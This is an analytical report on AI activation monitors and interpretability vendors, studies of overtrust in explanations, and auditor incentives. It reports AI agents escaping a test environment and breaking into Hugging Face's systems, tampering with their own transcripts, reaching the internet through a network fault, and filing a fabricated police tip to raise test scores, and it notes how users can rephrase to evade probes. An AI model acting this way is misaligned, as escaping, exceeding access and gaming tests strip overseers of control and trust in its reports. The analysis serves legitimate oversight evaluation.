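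The published comparisons disagree, partly because their test conditions differ. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the probes' training data. Probes that used a small number of sparse autoencoder features could match them on familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

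A month later, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes using sparse autoencoder features beat raw-activation probes when little computation was available while the model was in use. When more was available, it recommended prompted probing. In this method, the monitor adds a question to the text, such as whether the user is asking for something dangerous, and the probe reads the activations the model produces as it processes the question. Prompted probing works well with few training examples, but it saves less computation than ordinary probing because the model has to process the added question on every exchange. It therefore suits the second stage of a cascade better than the first.

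Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that attempts to use autoencoder features for work such as detecting lies have generally failed to beat simpler methods, and that different teams mapping the same model have found different features. The second problem matters for assurance because the readable list of features that a vendor shows a risk committee may then depend partly on how the vendor trained its autoencoder.

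A customer who wants the most accurate monitor should ask to see a plain probe on the raw activations as a baseline. A more readable monitor may still be worth buying, since it gives an engineer somewhere to start when it goes wrong, but the vendor should say how much less accurate it is than the probe.

### What developers report

Developers of the largest models have the best access to activations and the most traffic to monitor. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed monitoring cascades that start with a probe. Booth's November 2026 news report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, says that Anthropic's probes flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

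Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues, reports figures for a whole system instead of a probe alone. The system combines probes with two stages of classifiers. The first stage uses little computation to screen all traffic, and it passes suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design and refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, which people could review. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no attack that produced full answers to all eight test questions. These are strong results, but the system covers a narrow set of dangers that Anthropic defined in advance. The results also show how far a finished system can be from the 5.5 per cent in press summaries of Goodfire's monitor.

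Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are meant to detect misuse of the model for cyberattacks. Its researchers found that changing the probe's design solved the problem with long inputs, but that other changes, such as conversations with many turns or users who deliberately look for gaps, also required more varied training data. Pairing probes with a language model gave the best accuracy for the money.

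In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes form the first layer. Other models then examine the agents' reasoning and tool use, investigating agents read full transcripts, and people respond to alerts.

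OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so the system should be expected to catch it. An incident in September is better evidence because it was new. A model in training used a network fault to reach the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed compared with the other layers, and a replay of one incident doesn't show how many false alerts staff handle in an ordinary week.

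OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. The company still keeps models in training off the live internet. A customer that buys a monitor for its own agents may have none of the other layers.

### Cheating that the transcript doesn't show

Apart from cost, the argument for reading a model's activations is that its text can leave things out. Goodfire notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and that newer models seem better able to control what they write in their reasoning.

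Goodfire's researchers used simple synthetic examples of code to find the signal for reward hacking. They averaged the activations on examples of cheating and subtracted the average for honest examples. If the averages in a toy network were [0.7, 0.2, 0.5] for cheating and [0.3, 0.2, 0.4] for honest code, the difference would be [0.4, 0, 0.1]. Activations that point further in that direction would suggest cheating.

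The researchers then searched internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal along this direction. One was about manufacturers that design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another was about an AI system that converted aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a test in general, rather than a quirk of the training examples. This label has better support than most feature labels do.

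Goodfire says that its probes catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and that they work well outside their training data. It rightly puts "know" in quotation marks when it says that models know they are cheating. The evidence shows that the signal the probes detect accompanies cheating, but not that it is present every time a model cheats or that the model is aware of anything.

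The results also depend on what counts as cheating. Goodfire's description includes copying a remembered solution, which most customers would object to, and recognising that a task is a test, which many wouldn't. A broad definition raises the measured rate of cheating. It may also make the probe look more accurate, because recognising a test probably leaves a clear sign in the model's activations.

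### What a score is evidence for

A score of 93 per cent means that, at one threshold, a monitor caught 93 per cent of the sessions labelled bad in one test set from one model. The score is less precise when the test has fewer bad sessions. With 100 bad sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 86 and 97 per cent.

Showing that a monitor has a low false-flag rate takes a much larger test. In the example with one bad session in a thousand, at least half of the final flags are right only if the whole pipeline wrongly flags fewer than about 0.09 per cent of harmless sessions. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a vendor would have to run about 3,400 harmless sessions without a false flag. Even a perfect result on a few hundred harmless sessions can't support the claim.

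No test set covers a harm that its makers didn't think of. Booth reports that AI models have filed a fabricated homicide tip with the police, which probably no one would have built a probe for in advance. But Booth says the models did such things to raise their test scores, so a probe for reward hacking might have caught it. That is a reason to prefer probes for general states such as cheating over probes for particular topics. A vendor can test whether general probes catch unfamiliar harms only by keeping whole categories of harm out of the probe's training data and checking whether it detects them. A buyer should ask for that result separately, because an average over familiar and unfamiliar harms can hide it.

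An ordinary test set also lacks deliberate attempts to get past the monitor. A user who learns that a probe reacts to certain words can rephrase, so the vendor needs testers who do the same.

No independent test of a commercial activation monitor appears to be public. The closest work under way concerns OpenAI's own system. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, will assess OpenAI's monitoring during its largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developer. These assessments could produce the kind of evidence that customers of vendors such as Goodfire lack, although they will be about OpenAI's models and staff.

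Even a good independent result would apply to only one version of a model. Further training can change the direction that a probe reads, and a different model has different activations. A firm that replaces Kimi K3 with its successor will therefore need a new probe and a new test, even if the vendor's dashboard looks the same.

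## Do explanations lead people to trust a system too much?

In controlled experiments, explanations rarely help people notice when an AI system is wrong, and sometimes make people more likely to accept its mistakes. Most of these experiments study end users who act on one output at a time, such as doctors reading a suggested diagnosis, and a few study analysts who use explanation tools. The experiments leave out the executives and risk committees who approve systems for use and buy assurance.

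Trust is how people feel about a system, and reliance is whether they follow it. A doctor may give an AI model the highest trust score on a questionnaire and still overrule it. Researchers have mostly measured trust, probably because questionnaires are easy to run. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and only two that measured reliance. But a buyer needs to know whether staff will follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which only a test with known right answers can show.

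### Readable models and missed errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Within each experiment, everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

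The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, participants who could see the model's weights, including the $350,000, stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result.

The explanation in these experiments was perfectly accurate because the weights were the whole model, so better fidelity would not have helped. Staff at a lender that follows Cynthia Rudin's advice to use readable models may also miss bad predictions.

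Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment they warned a random half of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the price less, but this difference disappeared among those who were warned. Seeing the weights also did no harm in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. This is weaker evidence for making staff guess first, because the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the guess.

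Seeing the weights made people miss large errors, but it didn't make them more trusting in general. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights of a two-input model followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-input model. The study was also limited to members of the public recruited online, working with one simple model.

### Persuasive whether right or wrong

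Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared explanations with a simpler aid, a display of the AI's confidence. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, so that people and the AI could correct each other's mistakes.

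On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation, in which the attribution method LIME highlighted the most influential words, reached 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Suppose a reader judges 50 reviews, and the AI is right about 42 and wrong about 8. If she accepts 40 of its right answers and 3 of its wrong ones, she gets 45 reviews right. If an explanation leads her to accept 41 and 4 instead, she follows the AI more often but still gets 45 right.

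The same arithmetic shows how a merely persuasive explanation can look useful. In a task with two possible answers, a person's accuracy when working with an AI is

A = a·f + (1 − a)(1 − g)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of its right answers that she accepts, and g is the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. If an explanation raises both f and g by d, her accuracy changes by d(2a − 1). If the AI is right 87 per cent of the time, an explanation that makes her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer raises her accuracy by 7.4 points without improving her ability to spot errors.

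Bansal and colleagues suspected that something like this explained earlier successes. They looked at eight published tests in which people with explanations beat people alone, and in each of them the AI alone would have done better still. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent.

Users may like explanations that don't help them. On the law school questions, 63 per cent of people who saw explanations adapted from a test-preparation book said the AI's help was useful, against 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. A vendor that surveys its customers could therefore get good ratings for a product that doesn't improve their decisions.

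### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might be harder to mislead. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge why patients were struggling to breathe. Each clinician assessed two cases alone and then six with an AI model's predictions, three of which came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, presented as heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model relied on.

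Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study that tested a US Food and Drug Administration policy. The agency had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. In the study, heatmaps were supposed to expose the models' bias. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia even though its heatmap highlighted bone instead of lung.

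Clinicians who saw heatmaps did slightly better with the biased model than those who did not, though the study is sometimes taken as evidence that explanations create false trust. The gain of 2.3 points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have had no effect, or they may have reversed more than half of the harm the biased model caused. Either way, a hospital could not rely on them to protect against a biased model.

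A smaller test had a similar result with a useful model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5 per cent when they also saw an explanation, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

### Do the older results hold?

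Pooled results from many studies support the older finding that explanations add little to human performance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people do better with an explained AI than with no AI, but only slightly better than with the AI's answer alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias also reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the pooled average.

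Language models can explain a prediction in a fluent paragraph instead of a chart, and developers can instruct them to make the explanation convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model predicted from a few facts whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, then gave no explanation, a neutral one, a persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one. The 320 participants made 20 decisions each.

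People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong, and they were no more accurate. Bansal and colleagues had found the same with highlighted words. The effect on reliance was small, and each of the eight groups had only 40 people, so this experiment could have missed a modest change in accuracy. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

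Participants in both experiments learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could discover when the AI was unreliable. People at work often lack that feedback. A loan officer may wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

Marusich and colleagues also review other experiments from 2025, which had mixed results. Martens and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP results into short stories. Users found the stories more convincing than the SHAP results alone in 93 per cent of cases and understood the model better, but they agreed with its decisions no more often than before. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers. Danry and colleagues found that explanations written to mislead can persuade people more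 than accurate ones do. Their study most directly supports the worry that an explanation can raise confidence without being accurate.

### When explanations help people say no

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when checking them takes less effort than checking the answer. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Solving a hard maze takes time, but people can quickly check a route that is marked for them. Explanations that marked the AI's route made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so over-reliance is partly a choice rather than a fixed weakness. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

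This could explain much of the disagreement among the studies. A list of SHAP values for a refused loan can attribute the refusal partly to the applicant's card balances. The loan officer can look up the balances, but that won't show whether the model relied on them, let alone whether the applicant would have defaulted. A monitor's flag on a phone number or a log of an agent's actions is easier to check. Such tools may deserve more trust than attribution charts, even though they explain less about the model.

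Other conditions can also keep people from trusting an AI too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI in tutoring, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable when it was wrong. It also notes that people are more likely to question an AI whose visual and written explanations conflict. When Bansal and colleagues tested people on book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved their accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to ignore the AI.

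Showing the AI's confidence may work better than explaining its answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy, while written explanations did not. But the confidence levels have to be accurate. Neural networks often give poor estimates of their own chance of being wrong, so Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before using them.

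### Analysts misread the tools as well

The tools are made for analysts, who have more training than end users. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Each analyst used either SHAP or a model whose charts show directly how each input affects the prediction.

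On average, the analysts noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the jump at 38. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some said they trusted the tools because many other people used them.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real charts, but they rated its readiness for deployment about as highly and were no more likely to voice suspicion of the data, the model or the tool. Over two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment.

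In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024) gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. One group had no explanation tool, and each of the other groups had one.

| Tool | Average time | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| Charts from a readable model | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
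| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

People with a tool seem to have settled for the first plausible answer, while people without one read documentation and wrote their own code. The researchers had included tempting wrong answers, some of which matched a superficial reading of the charts, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. An analyst with a deadline might also accept a lower score in exchange for finishing in a quarter of the time, if she knew she was making that trade. She probably wouldn't know, because people with tools were more confident in their answers. People with tools also gave the model and its data higher ratings for practical uses, such as helping a bank decide on loans.

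### Nobody tested the approvers

None of these experiments tested how an executive or a risk committee decides on an approval paper. The closest is described in Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's blog post about research at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. Evaluators screened proposals unaided, with a language model's pass-or-reject recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The recommendation by itself brought their decisions closer to those of four human experts, and adding the rationale did not. But those evaluators judged one proposal after another, as end users do, whereas a risk committee makes a single decision that may affect a million customers.

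Analysts often choose the charts that a committee sees, which makes them the main link between the two audiences. Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked their survey participants how they would convince a customer that the model was the right one to deploy. Some said they would ask the customer to trust their judgment, and others said they would point to the charts and tell a story around them. A committee may therefore get an explanation that an analyst has already misread.

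Committees might do better than the people in these experiments because they have more time, their members can challenge each other, and a bank's committee can call on validators who didn't build the model. But they might do worse because members usually can't run the model themselves, so checking a chart takes them a lot of work, while accepting it has no immediate downside. If the maze studies are a guide, people in those conditions accept what they are given.

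A bank or regulator could test this fairly cheaply. It could give risk officers an approval paper for a model with a planted fault, and randomly include the real chart, a scrambled chart or no chart. If officers approved the model equally often with the real and scrambled charts, and less often with no chart, the chart would be making approval more likely without helping them judge the model.

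## Does the business depend on deployment seeming safe?

Part of it does. Vendors of compliance documents, and of monitoring priced by traffic, earn more when a customer's AI system is widely used. Customers for debugging and scientific research pay to learn what a model is doing wrong or what it has found, so a vendor can give them bad news and keep the account. No vendor appears to publish its revenue by product, so outsiders can't tell which kind of sale brings in most of the revenue.

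### The argument

The argument for dependence has four steps:

1. The firm that deploys an AI system pays the vendor.
2. That firm gains when a committee or a regulator approves the system.
3. The firm can't easily judge how good the vendor's evidence is.
4. Vendors who reassure their customers therefore sell more than vendors who find faults.

The first step holds for lenders and for most monitoring customers. It is weaker for the interpretability startups, which also sell to laboratories that want to learn biology from a model.

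The second step depends on who bears the harm when a system fails. Suppose a bank can choose between two vendors who charge the same. One passes every system, and the other finds a fault whenever there is one. If the system has no fault, the choice makes no difference. If it has one, the lenient vendor's customer deploys it and ends up with

G − sL

where G is the profit from deploying, L is the total harm the fault does, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the bank. The strict vendor's customer stays out and gets nothing. So the bank does better with the strict vendor only if sL is larger than G.

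Suppose the model would earn the bank $2 million and the fault would do $10 million of harm. If the fault makes the model approve people who then default, the bank bears nearly all of the harm, and the strict vendor saves it about $8 million. If the fault makes the model refuse people who would have repaid, the applicants bear most of the harm. If the bank's share is 10 per cent, it loses $1 million to the fault but is still $1 million ahead, so the strict vendor would cost it money. The bank would then deploy the model even if it knew about the fault, and a report describing the fault would only make deployment more awkward. The strict vendor becomes attractive again if the bank can repair the fault for less than its share of the harm.

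The person who picks the vendor may also have less at stake than the bank does. A manager whose bonus depends on launching this year may have changed jobs by the time the loans go bad.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents audits as a way to narrow the gap between what a company knows about itself and what investors, customers and regulators know. But the buyer of an audit has a similar problem, because a careless audit can produce the same document as a careful one. Analysts in experiments by Kaur and colleagues had this problem with explanation tools, and some accepted scrambled charts. Customers can check some products, though, for example by running a monitor on a few hundred sessions they know are bad and counting how many it catches.

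The fourth step doesn't follow for every vendor, because some firms earn their money by finding faults. Companies pay security testers to break into their networks, and a tester who finds nothing looks like poor value. Haize Labs does similar work on language models.

Vendors also tend to open their sales pitches with the risks of AI. When Goodfire announced its first funding in 2024, it cited a McKinsey survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence from unintended model behaviour. A later version of Goodfire's website said that customers used Ember to "deploy safe and adaptive AI systems in production". A vendor like this needs customers to believe that AI is risky without the product and safe enough with it, because otherwise they would not buy. It therefore has an incentive to overstate both the risk and how much its product reduces it.

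### Who pays for bad news?

The product lines differ most in whether the customer would still pay if the product showed that the system was unfit for use.

Banks that buy compliance documents mostly don't want them to contain bad findings. If a vendor's software showed that a lending model relied on a proxy for race, the bank would need to know, but it would not want the finding in the file it submits to examiners. Next time it might choose a vendor whose standard report wouldn't show it. The exception is a bank's own validators, who would welcome the same finding because their job is to challenge models and they look good when they catch a bad one. Demand for software that picks the reasons given in refusal notices doesn't depend on how good the model looks, because the law requires the reasons either way and the software doesn't evaluate the model.

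Customers pay for monitoring to find problems in individual sessions. A retailer that uses a probe to find phone numbers in messages expects it to find some, and would cancel if it never did. But if the monitor showed that a chatbot gave dangerous advice every day and nobody could fix it, the retailer would withdraw the chatbot and no longer need the monitor. Customers also notice false alarms sooner than misses, so there is steady pressure to raise the threshold for flagging a session.

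Customers who buy debugging tools pay to learn about a model's problems as early as possible. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* gives an example from ChatGPT. Before OpenAI released an update that turned out to flatter users, its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "off". Goodfire argues that with better debugging tools OpenAI might have traced that impression to a cause before release. That may be so, and a specific finding is harder to dismiss than an impression. But OpenAI had a warning without such tools and released the update anyway, so buying a debugging tool doesn't ensure that a customer will act on what it finds.

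A customer pays for training because its model is unfit as it stands. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, which introduces an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, lists removing nationalist or ideological biases from foreign-trained models among the uses of interpretability. A customer with such a model wants to know exactly how biased it is. Once the vendor has repaired the model, however, it has an incentive to persuade the customer that the repair worked. A vendor that sells both diagnosis and repair also has a reason to look for faults it knows how to fix.

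Scientific discovery depends least on deployment, because a laboratory can learn from a model that nobody has approved. If Goodfire had found that Prima Mente's Alzheimer's model was picking up which hospital had sent each blood sample, Prima Mente would have been disappointed, but it would have wanted to know before paying for a clinical study. But if the model itself becomes a diagnostic test, its owner needs approval like any other firm deploying a model.

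### What an invented customer is worth

A vendor that charges by use earns more when its customers deploy more. In August 2025, according to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the larger of the two Llama models on Ember and $0.35 for the smaller.

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on the larger model and runs it through Ember. Each conversation uses 4,000 tokens.

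| Stage | Conversations a month | Tokens a month | Vendor's monthly income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 5,000 | 20 million | $38 |
| Launch for simple claims only | 100,000 | 400 million | $760 |
| Full launch | 500,000 | 2 billion | $3,800 |
| Withdrawn | 0 | 0 | $0 |

During the pilot, the vendor's staff notice that the assistant sometimes tells customers they are covered for things their policies exclude. They can tell the insurer, which will spend six months fixing the problem and then launch in full, or they can say nothing, and the insurer will launch now.

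Over three years, the vendor takes in about $114,000 if it tells the insurer about the fault. If it says nothing, it takes in $136,800 provided the fault is never discovered, but only $45,600 if the fault is discovered after a year and the insurer withdraws the assistant and drops the vendor. On these figures, the vendor would expect to take in more by saying nothing if the chance of discovery is below about one in four.

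A policyholder with a rejected claim will complain, so this fault would probably be discovered, and an honest vendor would earn more, but a wrong reason on a credit refusal could go unnoticed permanently. The sums also leave out what the vendor would lose with other customers. A vendor on a flat yearly fee would lose nothing from the delay.

The amounts were small for Goodfire. Contrary Research reports that it limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute, so a customer running at the limit day and night would have paid about $49,000 a year at the listed price. That is far below the seven-figure deals that its co-founder Dan Balsam has described. Fast Company reports that Goodfire also earns money by sending field teams to help clients understand and control their models, and Goodfire's *our series b* says that the company uses its platform together with customers in a shared environment.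 Firms that charge for staff time have a different bias, because they earn more from a fault that takes months to fix than from a finding that ends the project.

Revenue is tied more closely to traffic for the monitor on Baseten, which is priced per million exchanges. Baseten also sells the computing that runs the model, so both it and the monitor's seller gain from every extra conversation.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

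Economists have run an experiment on auditors who are chosen and paid by the firms they audit, though nobody has run one on AI vendors' incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must hire an auditor who measures their pollution in three seasons a year and sends the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the smaller of these plants, which hire private audit firms, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

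Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The system was unreliable even though the rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip inaccurate auditors of their licences.

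The researchers worked with the regulator on a new system and tried it for two years on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives the split as 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
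- Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

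The colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without using the results to pay or punish anyone. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what came out of the chimney. For particles in the air, such as dust and soot, the results were:

| | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system: over the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
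| New system: between 75% and 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system had mostly reported readings slightly under the limit, which would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. That share was 23 percentage points lower in the new system, a fall of about 80 per cent. Plants in the new system also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

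The most telling evidence comes from audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it audited a plant in the new system, so the difference can't be explained by honest firms joining the new system and dishonest ones staying out.

The study can't show whether having someone else pay auditors is enough to make them honest, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package and can't separate their effects. They argue that the parts need each other. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would go on looking for lenient ones. The one clue about a single part is that reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but other things could have changed at the same time. Some false reporting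 continued under the new system, as the last row of the table shows.

The experiment also weakens the third step of the argument about AI vendors. The plants knew the evidence was poor and bought it because the regulator accepted it. A market can therefore reward reassurance even when every buyer is an expert, as long as someone else has to rely on the result.

### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are the best-known market of this kind. A company or bank that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this payment arrangement affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that had judged the same products, which were bundles of debt cut into slices of different risk. The team that monitored the products after sale was more accurate than the business-oriented team that rated them, and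 the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee over a rating it dislikes. But the issuer still chooses the agency and can choose another one next time. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any such market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

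### Where the comparison fails

An engineer who buys a tool to debug her own model has no reason to want a flattering answer. The plants in Gujarat didn't use their audits that way. They bought numbers to give the regulator and had little other use for them.

The Gujarat plants also had much more to lose from an accurate audit. In the year before the experiment, the authorities cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of the plants that later submitted audits, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Few firms that use AI face comparable penalties if a vendor's tool finds a fault, or if they don't use such a tool. A false clean result is therefore less valuable to them. Hardly any of them have to buy the tools, so a vendor can't rely on customers who only need the paperwork.

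Pollution auditors and rating agencies produce a separate result for each client or bond. Software vendors mostly ship the same product to everyone, so they can't easily shade the result for one customer, but the customer can. A lender that picks the comparison group for SHAP, or a company that sets the threshold on a monitor, can get a more favorable result from software that works exactly as the vendor says. In that case, the vendor's incentive affects the default settings and how prominently the software warns about changing them.

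The comparison fits best when a customer chooses a vendor to produce a document for someone else, such as a bank's file for examiners, and worst when the customer keeps the result to itself. The Gujarat remedy would also be harder to copy, because engineers there could repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but there is no comparable way to recheck the true reason for a credit refusal.

### Ties to model developers

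Anthropic might want outside evidence about its models, and it has a stake in Goodfire, a firm that could supply it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'* says, citing an earlier news report, that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup. The stake is probably small. Contrary Research puts Goodfire's value in that round at $200 million. If that includes the $50 million raised, the investors together bought a quarter of the company, and Anthropic was one of at least seven and didn't lead the round. Menlo Ventures, which led it, is also one of Anthropic's larger investors.

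There is no sign that Anthropic's stake in Goodfire has affected Goodfire's findings, but it could raise questions about some of them. Goodfire has published high rates of cheating for three leading open models, which compete with Anthropic's closed models. Goodfire had an innocent reason to choose open models, since outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. But a customer who uses such results to compare suppliers should know that Anthropic owns part of Goodfire.

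Developers might also be customers. Contrary Research says that several developers of the most advanced models use Ember in their internal evaluations. But when critics raised the possibility of selling to leading developers in an online discussion in February 2026, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said they would be terrible customers. He argued that there are only a few of them, that each would want exclusive rights, and that any deal large enough to be worth making would give the developer a strong reason to build the technology itself. He did not rule out selling them monitoring.

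One critic answered that a developer was more likely to buy the whole company, and OpenAI explored doing so. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Seyfferth (2026) covered the story in German on 16 November in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*.

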